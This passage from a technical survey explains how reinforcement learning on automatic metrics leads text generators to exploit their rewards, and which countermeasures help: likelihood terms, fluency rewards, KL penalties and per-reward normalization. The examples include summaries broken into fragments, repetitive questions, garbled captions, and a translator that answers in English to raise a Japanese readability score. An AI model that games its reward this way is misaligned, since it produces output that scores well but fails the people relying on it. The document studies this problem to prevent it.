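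Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make the same distinction for current reasoning models and leave reward hacking out of their analysis. These models write out their reasoning $z$ before an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and often receive a reward only for a correct answer. The expected reward depends on

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

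The reasoning can change in any way that doesn't lower this sum. A model that writes nonsense and then the right answer gets full reward. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's, which is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They prove that training on fixed example texts puts an upper limit on drift, but rewarding only answers does not. In their experiments, separate runs with the same starting model and data developed different linguistic habits, as expected when the reward doesn't constrain the wording.

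They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that answers correctly more often than people do counts as having drifted, even if it writes perfect English. The proof does not establish how much reward a model must lose to stay readable, and in the translation game the constrained networks did better.

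Self-play does not always make the language unreadable. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the negotiation game with OpenAI's large pretrained language model GPT-3.5. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the model was then trained to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores. Both players changed from round to round, and no reward favored English. In games with people, the model's average score still rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and the share of games that ended in agreement rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. These gains would hardly have been possible if the messages had become unreadable.

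The number of simulated games was similar to the 4,086 that Lewis and colleagues used for their final agent. But GPT-3.5 had learned English from far more text, and imitating whole successful dialogues is a gentler update than policy gradient, which also makes the words of failed dialogues less likely. The dialogues still became less varied, and with the original scoring they also became shorter and used fewer different words. When Liao and colleagues changed the rules so that one player's gain was the other's loss, the copies of the model got better at reaching agreements with each other, but in early tests even the best versions routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

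## Adding maximum likelihood to the objective

The most common protection against unreadable text was to keep training the model on human text with a maximum likelihood loss while also training it to maximize the metric reward. How well this works depends on the weight of the likelihood loss relative to the reward.

Most groups simply added the two losses, as Paulus and colleagues did for their summarizer:

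$$L_{mixed}=\gamma L_{RL}+(1-\gamma)L_{ML}$$

For each article, the program samples a summary to compute the reinforcement learning loss, uses the reference summary to compute the likelihood loss, and updates the network on both losses at once.

Lewis and colleagues alternated instead, making one likelihood update after every four reward updates. If the steps are small, this is close to a weighted sum of the two objectives, with the ratio of updates setting the weight. Alternating was convenient for their negotiation game because the simulated games had no reference replies, and it let the likelihood updates use separate games between people.

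A program can also start with likelihood and hand over to the reward on a schedule. Ranzato and colleagues did this in 2015 with a method they called MIXER, for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. (Cross-entropy is another name for the likelihood loss.)

### MIXER

MIXER divides each training sentence at a boundary $s$. The network learns the words before the boundary by maximum likelihood, and then samples the rest itself. With a reference $y^*$, sampled words $y$, a score $r$ and a baseline $b_t$ for each position, the loss is

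$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{s}\log p(y^*_t\mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},x)-\sum_{t=s+1}^{T}(r-b_t)\log p(y_t\mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_s,y_{s+1},\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

For headlines, the best schedule began with 20 epochs (passes through the training data) of likelihood alone. The reward then applied to the last two words for five epochs, the last four for the next five, and so on until it covered the whole headline. Because the program cut headlines off at 15 words, this second phase took eight stages, or another 40 epochs. The best schedule for captions was the same, while the one for translation began with 25 epochs of likelihood alone and extended the reward by three words at a time.

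The early stages are easy because the network has little to explore. If it has about 50 likely choices for each word, two free words give about 2,500 likely endings, while 15 free words give about $3\times10^{25}$ headlines. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi et al., 2018) describes this staged training as curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy versions of a task first.

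| Task and metric | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German-English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored best on all three tasks with greedy decoding. In translation, however, scheduled sampling achieved most of the gain without any reward, by training the network on some words it had generated itself.

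MIXER uses the likelihood loss to get training started and drops it by the last stage, so the loss does little to keep the final model fluent. Ranzato and colleagues found that a randomly initialized network failed to learn without the gradual schedule, even when they combined the two losses. They collected no human ratings. The headlines they print are mostly readable, though one reads "greece does not take radical measures" when the article only warned of bankruptcy if Greece failed to take them.

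Liu and colleagues later rebuilt MIXER for captions and found it slow, unstable and very sensitive to the schedule. Their first version, which used BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE together as the reward, scored 92.4 on CIDEr, below the 94.7 of plain maximum likelihood. Replacing the original optimizer with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, raised the score to 99.1. Their own method, which used rollouts and no likelihood term after the warm start, reached 101.3.

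The 99.1 was the best of ten runs with different learning rates and baseline settings. The first 500,000 updates of each run brought no improvement, because the schedule began with more likelihood training and the network had already learned all it could from that. The optimizer evidently caused much of the trouble. But a moving boundary also adds settings to tune, and the groups that later trained summarizers on ROUGE generally used a warm start followed by a weighted sum.

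### Twelve to one

Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, which leaves a weight of 0.0016 for the likelihood loss. The likelihood loss has more influence than this weight alone would indicate, because the two losses are very different in size before weighting. The likelihood loss counts each reference word fully, whereas the self-critical loss scales each sampled word's contribution by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is usually small.

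Suppose a sampled summary scores 0.02 higher than the greedy one on a scale from 0 to 1. Its words get a weight of $0.9984\times0.02=0.020$, compared with 0.0016 for the reference words, a ratio of about 12 to 1. If the difference is 0.10, the ratio is about 62 to 1. If the two summaries tie, the reward has no effect and the network learns only from the reference.

The two losses can affect the network more equally than these ratios suggest. The change in a word's logit is also proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's current probability, and a network tends to assign higher probabilities to its own words than to the reference's. With probabilities of 0.9 for a sampled word and 0.3 for a reference word, the changes are $0.020\times0.1=0.0020$ and $0.0016\times0.7=0.0011$, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. Reward updates also partly cancel out, since some samples score above the greedy summary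 and others below it, while the likelihood loss raises the probability of the same reference words every time.

In Google's translator, Wu and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 1 and the likelihood a weight that was typically 0.017. For a translation that scores 0.02 above the average of the 15 sampled translations, the reward term counts only 1.2 times as much as the likelihood term. Relative to the reward, likelihood counted about ten times as much as in the summarizer, which may be one more reason why human raters noticed no decline. Wu and colleagues added the likelihood term to stabilize training, while Paulus and colleagues added it to improve readability.

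### How large a fault the term can suppress

A simplified choice shows what such weights can achieve. At some point in a text, the network can either write the good word that the reference has there or make a bad choice, such as a stray full stop, that raises the metric's score by $D$. If the bad choice has probability $p$, and the network faces this choice equally often in references and in its own samples, training maximizes

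$$\gamma\,p\,D+(1-\gamma)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the probability that the good word keeps:

$$1-p=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma D}$$

If the right-hand side is above 1, the bad choice disappears. With $\gamma=0.9984$ and $D=0.02$, the good word has a probability of only 0.08, so greedy decoding picks the bad one. The good word's probability stays above one half only if the bad choice gains less than 0.0032, about a third of a ROUGE point. With Google's weights, the limit is 0.034.

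A third of a point is a low limit, but many gains from filler are even smaller. Suppose a 53-word summary has a ROUGE-L score of 0.369 and its reference is the same length. Adding one word that has a 30% chance of matching raises the expected score by about 0.002, or 0.2 points. Even a weight of 0.0016 can therefore stop the network from padding its summaries, but it would not stop a trick that gains a whole point.

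### Text that no reference contains

The calculation assumes that the same choice occurs in the references, but often it does not. The likelihood loss only evaluates predictions that follow human text. After "a man riding a horse on a", the loss makes a noun such as "beach" more probable and the end mark less probable, because "on a" is common in references and is usually followed by a noun. This directly discourages captions that stop there.

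No reference contains anything like the ending of the Jenson Button summary, "In. . . And. .", so the likelihood loss never directly trains the network on what to write after such fragments. It helps only indirectly. It makes the first fragment less likely, and because the network uses the same parameters in both situations, what it learns from the references partly carries over. This mismatch between the references and the model's own output is called exposure bias. Training on the model's own samples was supposed to correct it, but the reward for those samples doesn't measure grammar.

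A likelihood term may not always be enough. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) trained another CNN/Daily Mail summarizer with ROUGE-L as the reward, and ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles. Average readability was 7.07 for the original model and 2.14 for the ROUGE-trained one, a larger drop than in the 2017 experiment. The ROUGE-trained model's summaries often started well but became meaningless as they got longer, as one would expect if the network had drifted into text unlike any reference.

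The paper says that all its reward-trained models used the mixed loss, but it gives the value of $\gamma$ only for the models with other rewards. If the ROUGE model used the 2017 value, a weight that had kept one summarizer as readable as a model trained with maximum likelihood failed badly in another. If its loss had no effective likelihood term, the result instead confirms the effect of training on ROUGE alone.

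### How researchers chose the weight

Paulus and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a correction for the different sizes of the two losses and don't report results for any other mixture. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a program to write Chinese headlines with a ROUGE-L reward. They chose the weights that gave the highest ROUGE-L score on validation data, which were 0.95 for the reward and 0.05 for likelihood. This is risky, because the likelihood term is there to prevent damage that ROUGE does not detect. By the same test, Paulus and colleagues would have picked the version without a likelihood term, which had their highest ROUGE-L score and the worst readability.

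Scialom and colleagues tried $\gamma$ values of 0.5 and 0.9984 for rewards that combined ROUGE-L with a test of whether a program could answer questions from the summary. They reported the results for 0.5, which were better. In their formula, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9984 to 0.5 raises the weight on likelihood from 0.0016 to 0.5, but they took the lower value as a sign that their rewards did not need the likelihood loss to keep summaries readable. One of these models got 6.96 for readability, almost as high as before reward training. The better reward may explain this score, but so may the weight on likelihood, which was about 300 times higher.

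The table compares the weights for a sample that scores 0.02 above its baseline.

| | Sampled word | Reference word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | 0.020 | 0.0016 | 12 to 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.020 | 0.017 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Xu and colleagues, ROUGE reward | 0.019 | 0.05 | 1 to 2.6 |
| Scialom and colleagues, question rewards | 0.010 | 0.5 | 1 to 50 |

The ratios differ by a factor of about 600, although all four systems mixed the same two losses. The value of $\gamma$ is hard to interpret without knowing how the reward is scaled and whether it has a baseline. Zhang and colleagues used 0.99, which appears to put less weight on the reward than 0.9984 does, but they subtracted no baseline. A sample with a ROUGE-L score of 0.35 therefore had a weight of 0.35 against 0.01 for the reference, or 35 to 1, even if it was worse than the model's usual output.

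### A different weight for every headline

Xu and colleagues wanted headlines that attract readers, so they trained a classifier to recognize sensational ones and used its score, from 0 to 1, as the reward. The classifier labeled only 65 of 100 test headlines correctly. Reinforcement learning produced one headline that ended, in translation, with "this message message pity introduction", and the classifier scored it 0.99996.

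A constant likelihood term creates a conflict here. If the human headline is dull, imitating it makes the program's headlines duller, while the reward pushes the other way. Xu and colleagues therefore let the classifier's score for the human headline, $\alpha(y^*)$, set the weights:

$$L=(1-\alpha(y^*))\,L_{RL}+\alpha(y^*)\,L_{ML}$$

The program imitates human headlines when they are sensational and relies on the reward when they are dull. The same formula would be useless with ROUGE because a reference always scores perfectly against itself, which would give the reward no weight.

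Most headlines in the training data were dull, so the weights averaged 0.761 for the reward and 0.239 for likelihood, and the program still wrote some unnatural phrases. Xu and colleagues removed headlines that scored below 0.1, which they say worked very well. For comparison, they trained another version with a fixed weight of 0.5 for each loss, which they chose to get rid of unnatural phrases. Ten people judged headlines for 50 articles.

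| Training | Sensational | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 42.6% | 80.0% |
| Sensationalism reward, fixed weights | 51.8% | 79.4% |
| Sensationalism reward, weights set per headline | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| Human headlines | 57.8% | 80.6% |

Adjusting the weights made the headlines more sensational than fixed weights did, but no more fluent. This makes sense because the formula measures how dull the human headline is, which is unrelated to the risk of broken text. A dull headline can still teach good grammar, but the formula gives it almost no weight. Both versions produced fluent headlines only after Xu and colleagues had read the output and adjusted the training by hand.

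### Supervised terms in large language models

OpenAI used a likelihood term in InstructGPT to keep the model from losing other abilities, rather than to keep its sentences intact, as in the summarizers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a variant called PPO-ptx, which combines the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO with a likelihood loss on text from the model's pretraining data. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the extra loss was meant to repair declines on public language-processing tests. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 with or without the extra loss.

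Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that a supervised loss also guards against over-optimization, in which training raises a learned reward while the answers get worse. They added such a loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

Their smallest example has three possible answers, whose true values are 1 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The only training data is one comparison, in which somebody preferred $a$ to $b$. DPO then minimizes

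$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for an answer and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Any model that never gives answer $b$ achieves the minimum, including one that gives the worthless answer $c$ half the time. Nothing in the data says that $c$ is bad. Adding $\log\pi(a)$ to the objective solves the problem, because $a$ can reach a probability of 1 only if $c$ falls to zero. A likelihood term on good text can thus suppress bad text that never appears in the data, as long as the bad text competes with the good text for the same probability.

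They again chose a small weight. The supervised loss counts for 0.005, while the preference loss initially counts for 0.5, or 100 times as much. But the preference loss counts for less as the model learns to favor the preferred answers, while the supervised loss keeps its weight.

They also prove that, with enough comparisons of the right kind, their method comes close to the best answers by people's true preferences. The proof covers rewards that are uncertain because the data is limited, but not ROUGE or CIDEr, which would score a fragment wrongly however much data one had. In the experiments, with GPT-4 as the judge, the new method beat plain DPO in only 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for another, and either result could be chance.

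### Mixing losses to train reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have returned to these combinations to train models that solve math and programming problems. The likelihood part is now usually called supervised fine-tuning and uses worked solutions, often from a stronger model. The reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

The method in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) closely resembles MIXER. The model receives the beginning of an expert's solution and writes the rest, and the beginnings get shorter as training goes on. Imitating the expert can cause the model to write extremely long solutions or never finish them, and the paper recommends weakening the influence of the expert's text when this happens.

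Other methods adjust the weights on imitation and reward during training. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some set the weights by how often the model's answers are correct or how uncertain its predictions are, and one learns the best balance. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) shifts smoothly from imitation to reward on a fixed schedule. Some methods instead choose imitation or reward for each problem, depending on how hard it is or whether the model can already solve it.

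It is unclear whether this improves on the simpler sequence of a warm start followed by training on the reward alone. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared the options on school mathematics. Reinforcement learning was slow without a warm start, and the advantage of a warm start was largest early in training and then shrank. The paper attributes this decline to the loss of guidance from worked solutions, and also concludes that some supervised updates do not help the reward. However, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (April 2026) favored the two separate stages.

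*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) notes that the two-stage sequence is also standard practice among leading models. Without the supervised stage, a model can barely write well-formed code, so it gets too little reward to learn from, like the random networks that Ranzato and colleagues could not train. By Sullivan and Koller's argument, though, nothing in the reward limits how far the wording of the reasoning drifts after that stage ends.

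## Rewarding fluency with a language model

A fluency reward scores the text the model generates, which a likelihood term never does. Researchers first train a separate language model on ordinary text. During reinforcement learning, this language model computes the probability of each sampled output, and the training program turns that probability into part of the reward.

### From a probability to a reward

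Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to rewrite difficult sentences in simpler English. Their main reward was SARI, an overlap metric that compares the output with both the original sentence and the reference and gives credit for words rightly added, kept or deleted. SARI tracks fluency less well than BLEU does, so they added a reward for fluency. For an output of $T$ words, it is

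$$r_F=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{LM}(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)$$

This is the geometric mean of the word probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. The language model was trained only on simple sentences.

Dividing by $T$ matters because every extra word lowers the total log-probability. Ten words with a probability of 0.2 each total −16.1, while three words with a probability of 0.05 each total −9.0. The total is therefore higher for the three unlikely words, even though the geometric mean is higher for the ten likely ones (0.2 versus 0.05).

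Zhang and Lapata gave simplicity a weight of 1, fluency 0.5, and similarity in meaning to the original 0.25. Crowd workers rated 100 simplified news sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Reinforcement learning raised simplicity from 2.56 to 3.10, while fluency barely changed, from 3.63 to 3.65. But they had no version without the fluency reward, so something else may have kept the output grammatical. The network could copy grammatical phrases from the original sentence, and the training introduced the reward gradually, as in MIXER. The network still made some errors. In one sentence, it replaced "burdened" and wrote "They were so sicker by the past".

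### A simplifier with and without the fluency reward

*Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2 to simplify paragraphs of news without reference simplifications. One part of the reward was a readability formula that rates text as easier when its sentences are shorter. Without a fluency reward, the model's version of a story about a Mars rover begins "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone — 3,000 days on. The of.." With the full reward, it wrote that the rover "has now passed 3,000 days of travel on the surface of Mars". In this one example, the model without the fluency reward used full stops to cut sentences short, much as the ROUGE-trained summarizer did in its text about Jenson Button.

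The simplifier's fluency score compares the output with the original paragraph. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per word, the score is

$$1-\frac{\ell(\text{original})-\ell(\text{output})}{1.3}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. An output gets full marks if its words are at least as probable as the original's, on average, and zero if they are only about 27% as probable. Unusual names count less against the output because they also lower the original's probability. The maximum also means that the model gains nothing from being more predictable than the original.

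Laban and colleagues multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so a fluency score of zero makes the whole reward zero, however simple the text is. In a weighted sum like Zhang and Lapata's, a large enough gain in the other scores can make up for lost fluency.

Some of the same researchers had used a weighted sum for a summarizer, which Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained without reference summaries. Their program removes 15 keywords from an article, and a second network tries to guess them with the help of the summary. The coverage score is the share of blanks it fills correctly, minus the share it can fill without the summary. Laban and colleagues point out that this score alone gives the summarizer no reason to use punctuation, articles or pronouns, because none of them are keywords. They therefore added a fluency score, from roughly 0 to 1,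 based on the log-probability under a version of GPT-2 trained further on news:

$$\text{reward}=5\cdot\text{coverage}+\text{fluency}$$

If each keyword occurs once, recovering one more keyword raises coverage by $1/15$ and the reward by 0.33. The summarizer can therefore lose a third of the fluency scale to recover a single keyword without lowering its reward.

### Predictable text scores well

For *The Summary Loop*, the first author checked 200 summaries from each of three systems for ungrammatical sentences, without knowing which system had produced each summary. The table compares the results with the average fluency scores.

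| Summaries | Fluency score | With an ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0.508 | 7% |
| Bottom-Up | 0.538 | 15% |
| Summary Loop | 0.627 | 18% |
| Human-written | 0.612 | not checked |

Systems with higher fluency scores produced ungrammatical summaries more often. Three systems and one judge are not much evidence, but the Summary Loop, the only system trained on the score, scored higher than even the human summaries, although nearly a fifth of its summaries had errors such as "She is the same condition." The pointer-generator network mostly copied long passages from the articles. These passages are usually grammatical but contain details that a language model cannot predict.

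The fluency score shows the same weakness on headlines written by people. "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" scored 0.75, while "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" scored 0.16. The second is normal for a sports page, but its names and football jargon are hard to predict. A generator can therefore raise its score by leaving out specific details. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the score encourages likely sequences of words, which are not necessarily grammatical.

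Repetition can also raise the score, because a phrase that has already appeared in a text is more likely to appear again. Suppose the words of a phrase have an average probability of 0.1 the first time and 0.9 in each repetition. The geometric mean is 0.10 for one copy, 0.30 for two and 0.58 for five. Dividing by length removes the advantage of very short texts but rewards this kind of repetition.

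### Better scores and worse questions

Hosking and Riedel (2019) saw this happen in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*. They trained a network to write a question that matched a given passage and answer. They started from a maximum-likelihood model and kept a likelihood term during reinforcement learning. One reward was low perplexity under a language model, and another was how accurately a question-answering program found the intended answer.

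For a passage about the founders of the United Methodist Church, the network trained on the language-model reward wrote "according to the writings of the church 's founders" over and over. The network trained on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?", which is malformed as a question but points to a word beside the answer. That network's questions had an average perplexity 226 points higher than before reinforcement learning.

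Combining the two rewards improved both scores, but people thought the questions had become worse. Perplexity fell by 16.3 points, more than with the language-model reward alone, and the question-answering score rose by 2.0. For the human evaluation, three workers rated each of 300 questions from 1 to 5.

| Questions | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Language-model and question-answering rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
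| Both rewards and an adversarial classifier | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human-written | 4.67 | 4.72 |

The classifier learned to tell human questions from generated ones, and the network got a reward for questions that the classifier labeled as human. Hosking and Riedel kept updating the classifier during training, much as in the picture-story experiment, but here it did not help. They concluded that the classifier never learned a useful distinction and only added noise.

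Across all the rated questions, the language model's score correlated with human ratings of fluency at only 0.355. The score was good at identifying the worst questions but poor at separating mediocre ones from good ones. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggested generating several questions and using the scores to choose among them, rather than for training. Choosing among a few ordinary outputs is far less likely to exploit errors in the score than thousands of training updates are.

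The *Keep it Simple* generator also learned to exploit its language model, for example by changing capitalization. Laban and colleagues added a classifier trained to distinguish the generator's paragraphs from real ones, and retrained it after every 2,000 new examples. A similar method failed for question writing, so its success evidently depends on the task and the classifier.

### Rules against particular faults

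The Summary Loop also needed rules against faults that its fluency score did not prevent. Its training program subtracted 2 points from the reward if a summary repeated a three-word sequence or reached the length limit without an end mark. At one stage, the summarizer wrote only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z" and filled in names from the article, so the program also kept the last 100 summaries and applied the same penalty when the same word appeared at the same position in more than half of them.

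Two points are worth about six keywords and exceed the usual range of the fluency score. By the end of training, only 2% of summaries repeated a three-word sequence, 5% lacked end punctuation and 2.5% followed a stock pattern. But 18% had ungrammatical sentences. Such rules work only against faults that the designers have noticed and can describe in code.

In *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning*, Yang, Tsai and colleagues (2022) used a less rigid penalty. They trained a captioner on pictures of objects that were missing from its captioned training data. Since these pictures had no reference captions, the reward came from CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches a picture. The captioner could raise this score by naming the same object repeatedly, as in "a counter with cans of cans".

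Their penalty pairs each word $w_i$ with another word $w_{a(i)}$ in the caption, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. With each word represented by a vector, the resulting reward is

$$r_{rep}=1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\cos\big(w_i,w_{a(i)}\big)$$

An exact repetition has a cosine of 1 and so lowers the reward most, but near-synonyms lower it too. Without this term, CIDEr fell from 96.3 to 89.1, while SPICE, which ignores repeated mentions of an object, fell only from 14.1 to 13.9.

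### A classifier for broken captions

CLIP learned to match pictures with text, not to predict the next word, so it does not reliably recognize bad grammar. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) used it as a reward to train captioners on the COCO photographs. The researchers hoped for more specific captions than those produced by training on CIDEr, which rewards similarity to human captions, because the human captions in COCO often mention only the most obvious objects.

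A model trained with CLIP's score as the only reward wrote a caption for a picture of an airport that ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". A retrieval program given the model's captions ranked the right picture first 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for human captions. But the captions' average CIDEr score was 11.2, compared with 110.3 for the maximum-likelihood model.

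The researchers then built a grammar score. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to distinguish the damaged captions from the originals. Its output $g$ is the estimated probability that a caption is grammatical, and the new reward was

$$r=2\cdot\text{CLIP score}+g$$

The captioner now described the airport as "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". The average CIDEr score rose to 71.0, and the right picture still came first in 35.8% of searches. On the paper's matching metric, captions from the CLIP-only model averaged 0.86 and the new ones 0.79. If the training scores differed by a similar amount, broken text gained about 0.13 after that difference was doubled, while $g$ could subtract as much as 1.

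This grammar score has an advantage over a language model's probability, which repetition can raise, because repetition was one of the faults the classifier had learned to detect. A fixed classifier may still miss faults unlike those in its training examples.

Ten people compared the new model's captions with another model's for 50 pictures. They preferred the new model to a CIDEr-trained one by 51.0% to 30.8%. Its lead over the model trained with maximum likelihood, 49.0% to 41.8%, is small enough to be chance. The questions covered the overall caption, background, objects, attributes and relations, so grammar could affect the answers but was not rated separately. Nobody rated the model trained on CLIP's score alone.

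### Penalizing distance from the starting model

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, compared two ways of using the model from before reinforcement learning as a guide. Write $p_0$ for that model's probabilities, $\pi$ for those of the model in training, and $\beta$ for the weight of the guide. The simpler method adds the log-probability under $p_0$ to the reward:

$$J_{add}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)+\beta\log p_0(y)\big]$$

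The alternative subtracts a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models:

$$J_{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)}\Big]$$

Splitting the logarithm shows how they differ:

$$J_{KL}=J_{add}+\beta H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y)]$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more texts.

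$J_{add}$ is an average of fixed scores, so it is highest when the model always writes the text with the best score. If every text has the same reward, that is the most probable text under $p_0$. This text can be much worse than the model's ordinary output. GPT-2, for example, repeated itself far more with greedy decoding than with sampling. With equal rewards, $J_{KL}$ is instead highest when $\pi=p_0$, so the model doesn't change.

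To find the optimum of $J_{KL}$ for unequal rewards, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\pi^*(y)-\beta\log p_0(y)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J_{KL}$ cancels $p_0$ and leaves

$$J_{KL}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\Big]$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The expectation in the second term is another divergence. It is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets $p_0$ as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), on simulating reinforcement learning, includes the same proof.

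### A small penalty lets the broken text win

Suppose a model can write only three texts, and the metric gives the highest reward to the broken one. The last two columns show the optimal probabilities under the divergence penalty.

| Text | Probability before | Reward | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent A | 0.600 | 0.4 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
| Fluent B | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.64 | almost 0 |
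| Broken | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.01 | almost 1 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies the probability of A by $e^4$, or about 55, that of B by 148 and that of the broken text by 1,097, before dividing by $Z$. The broken text has the largest factor, but its initial probability was so low that it remains rare. At $\beta=0.01$, its factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times B's. B was initially only 399 times as likely as the broken text, so the broken text becomes much more likely than B.

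The broken text overtakes B when

$$\frac{0.7-0.5}{\beta}>\log\frac{0.399}{0.001}$$

This happens when $\beta$ is below 0.033. Adding $\beta\log p_0$ to the reward gives the same threshold. With that reward, the best policy always writes the broken text below the threshold, fluent text B from there until $\beta$ reaches about 0.245, and fluent text A after that. The entropy term therefore preserves variety, but only a larger $\beta$ or a better reward raises the gain in reward that broken text needs to overtake fluent text.

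Korbak and colleagues argue that training on reward alone leads to "distribution collapse", in which the model writes only its highest-scoring texts. They cite the unreadable summaries from ROUGE training as an example. Collapse explains the loss of variety, but the summaries would still be readable if ROUGE did not wrongly give unreadable text the highest scores. Korbak and colleagues note that one could argue that only the best output matters in summarization, but they see other benefits in keeping a full distribution.

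Jaques and colleagues tested their methods on melodies. After maximum-likelihood training on 30,000 songs, 63.3% of the notes their network produced were in excessively repeated runs. They then rewarded it for following rules from a composition textbook. When trained on this reward alone, the network moved so far from the original model that the original gave its notes almost as low a probability as random notes. The version that added the original model's log-probability to the reward and the two with a divergence penalty all stayed closer to the original and reduced repeated notes to almost zero.

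Listeners preferred all three versions to the original network. They did not significantly prefer the better divergence version to the one with the added log-probability, so the entropy term had no clear benefit here. But Jaques and colleagues sampled notes from the log-probability version, with higher-valued notes more likely, instead of always choosing the highest-valued one. This restored some of the variety that this version should lose in theory.

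In another experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a model to generate text codes for drug-like molecules. The model learned to produce long strings of the letter C, for carbon, which earned an unrealistically high reward, and the researchers had to add a penalty for them. The final molecules were still simple and rich in carbon. The researchers attribute this partly to carbon's high probability in the original model, which meant that staying close to that model did little to discourage it.

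### Translations in the wrong language

A more recent failure came from combining a reward for accurate translation with one for readability. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese or Chinese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned metric that scored how closely a translation matched the reference. The other was a readability score, from jReadability for Japanese and TRank for Chinese.

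Standard GRPO adds the rewards first and only then standardizes the totals within each group of samples, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+5^2}}=0.20\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{5}{\sqrt{1^2+5^2}}=0.98$$

Readability varied more than BLEURT in the Japanese experiment. A Llama model with three billion parameters first learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped using Japanese. Asked to translate a sentence about technology, it wrote in English that "our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This scored 0.99 on the Japanese readability formula and 0.57 on BLEURT, while a Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69. The English sentence gained 0.59 in readability and lost only 0.12 in BLEURT.

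MO-GRPO standardizes each reward separately before adding them. In the example with two uncorrelated rewards, both correlations become 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a direct fix for Chinese. They used a language detector and gave any output in another language a very bad readability score. The table shows the results for Llama. GPT-4o-mini judged the translations against those the model produced before training.

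| Training | Not in Chinese | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
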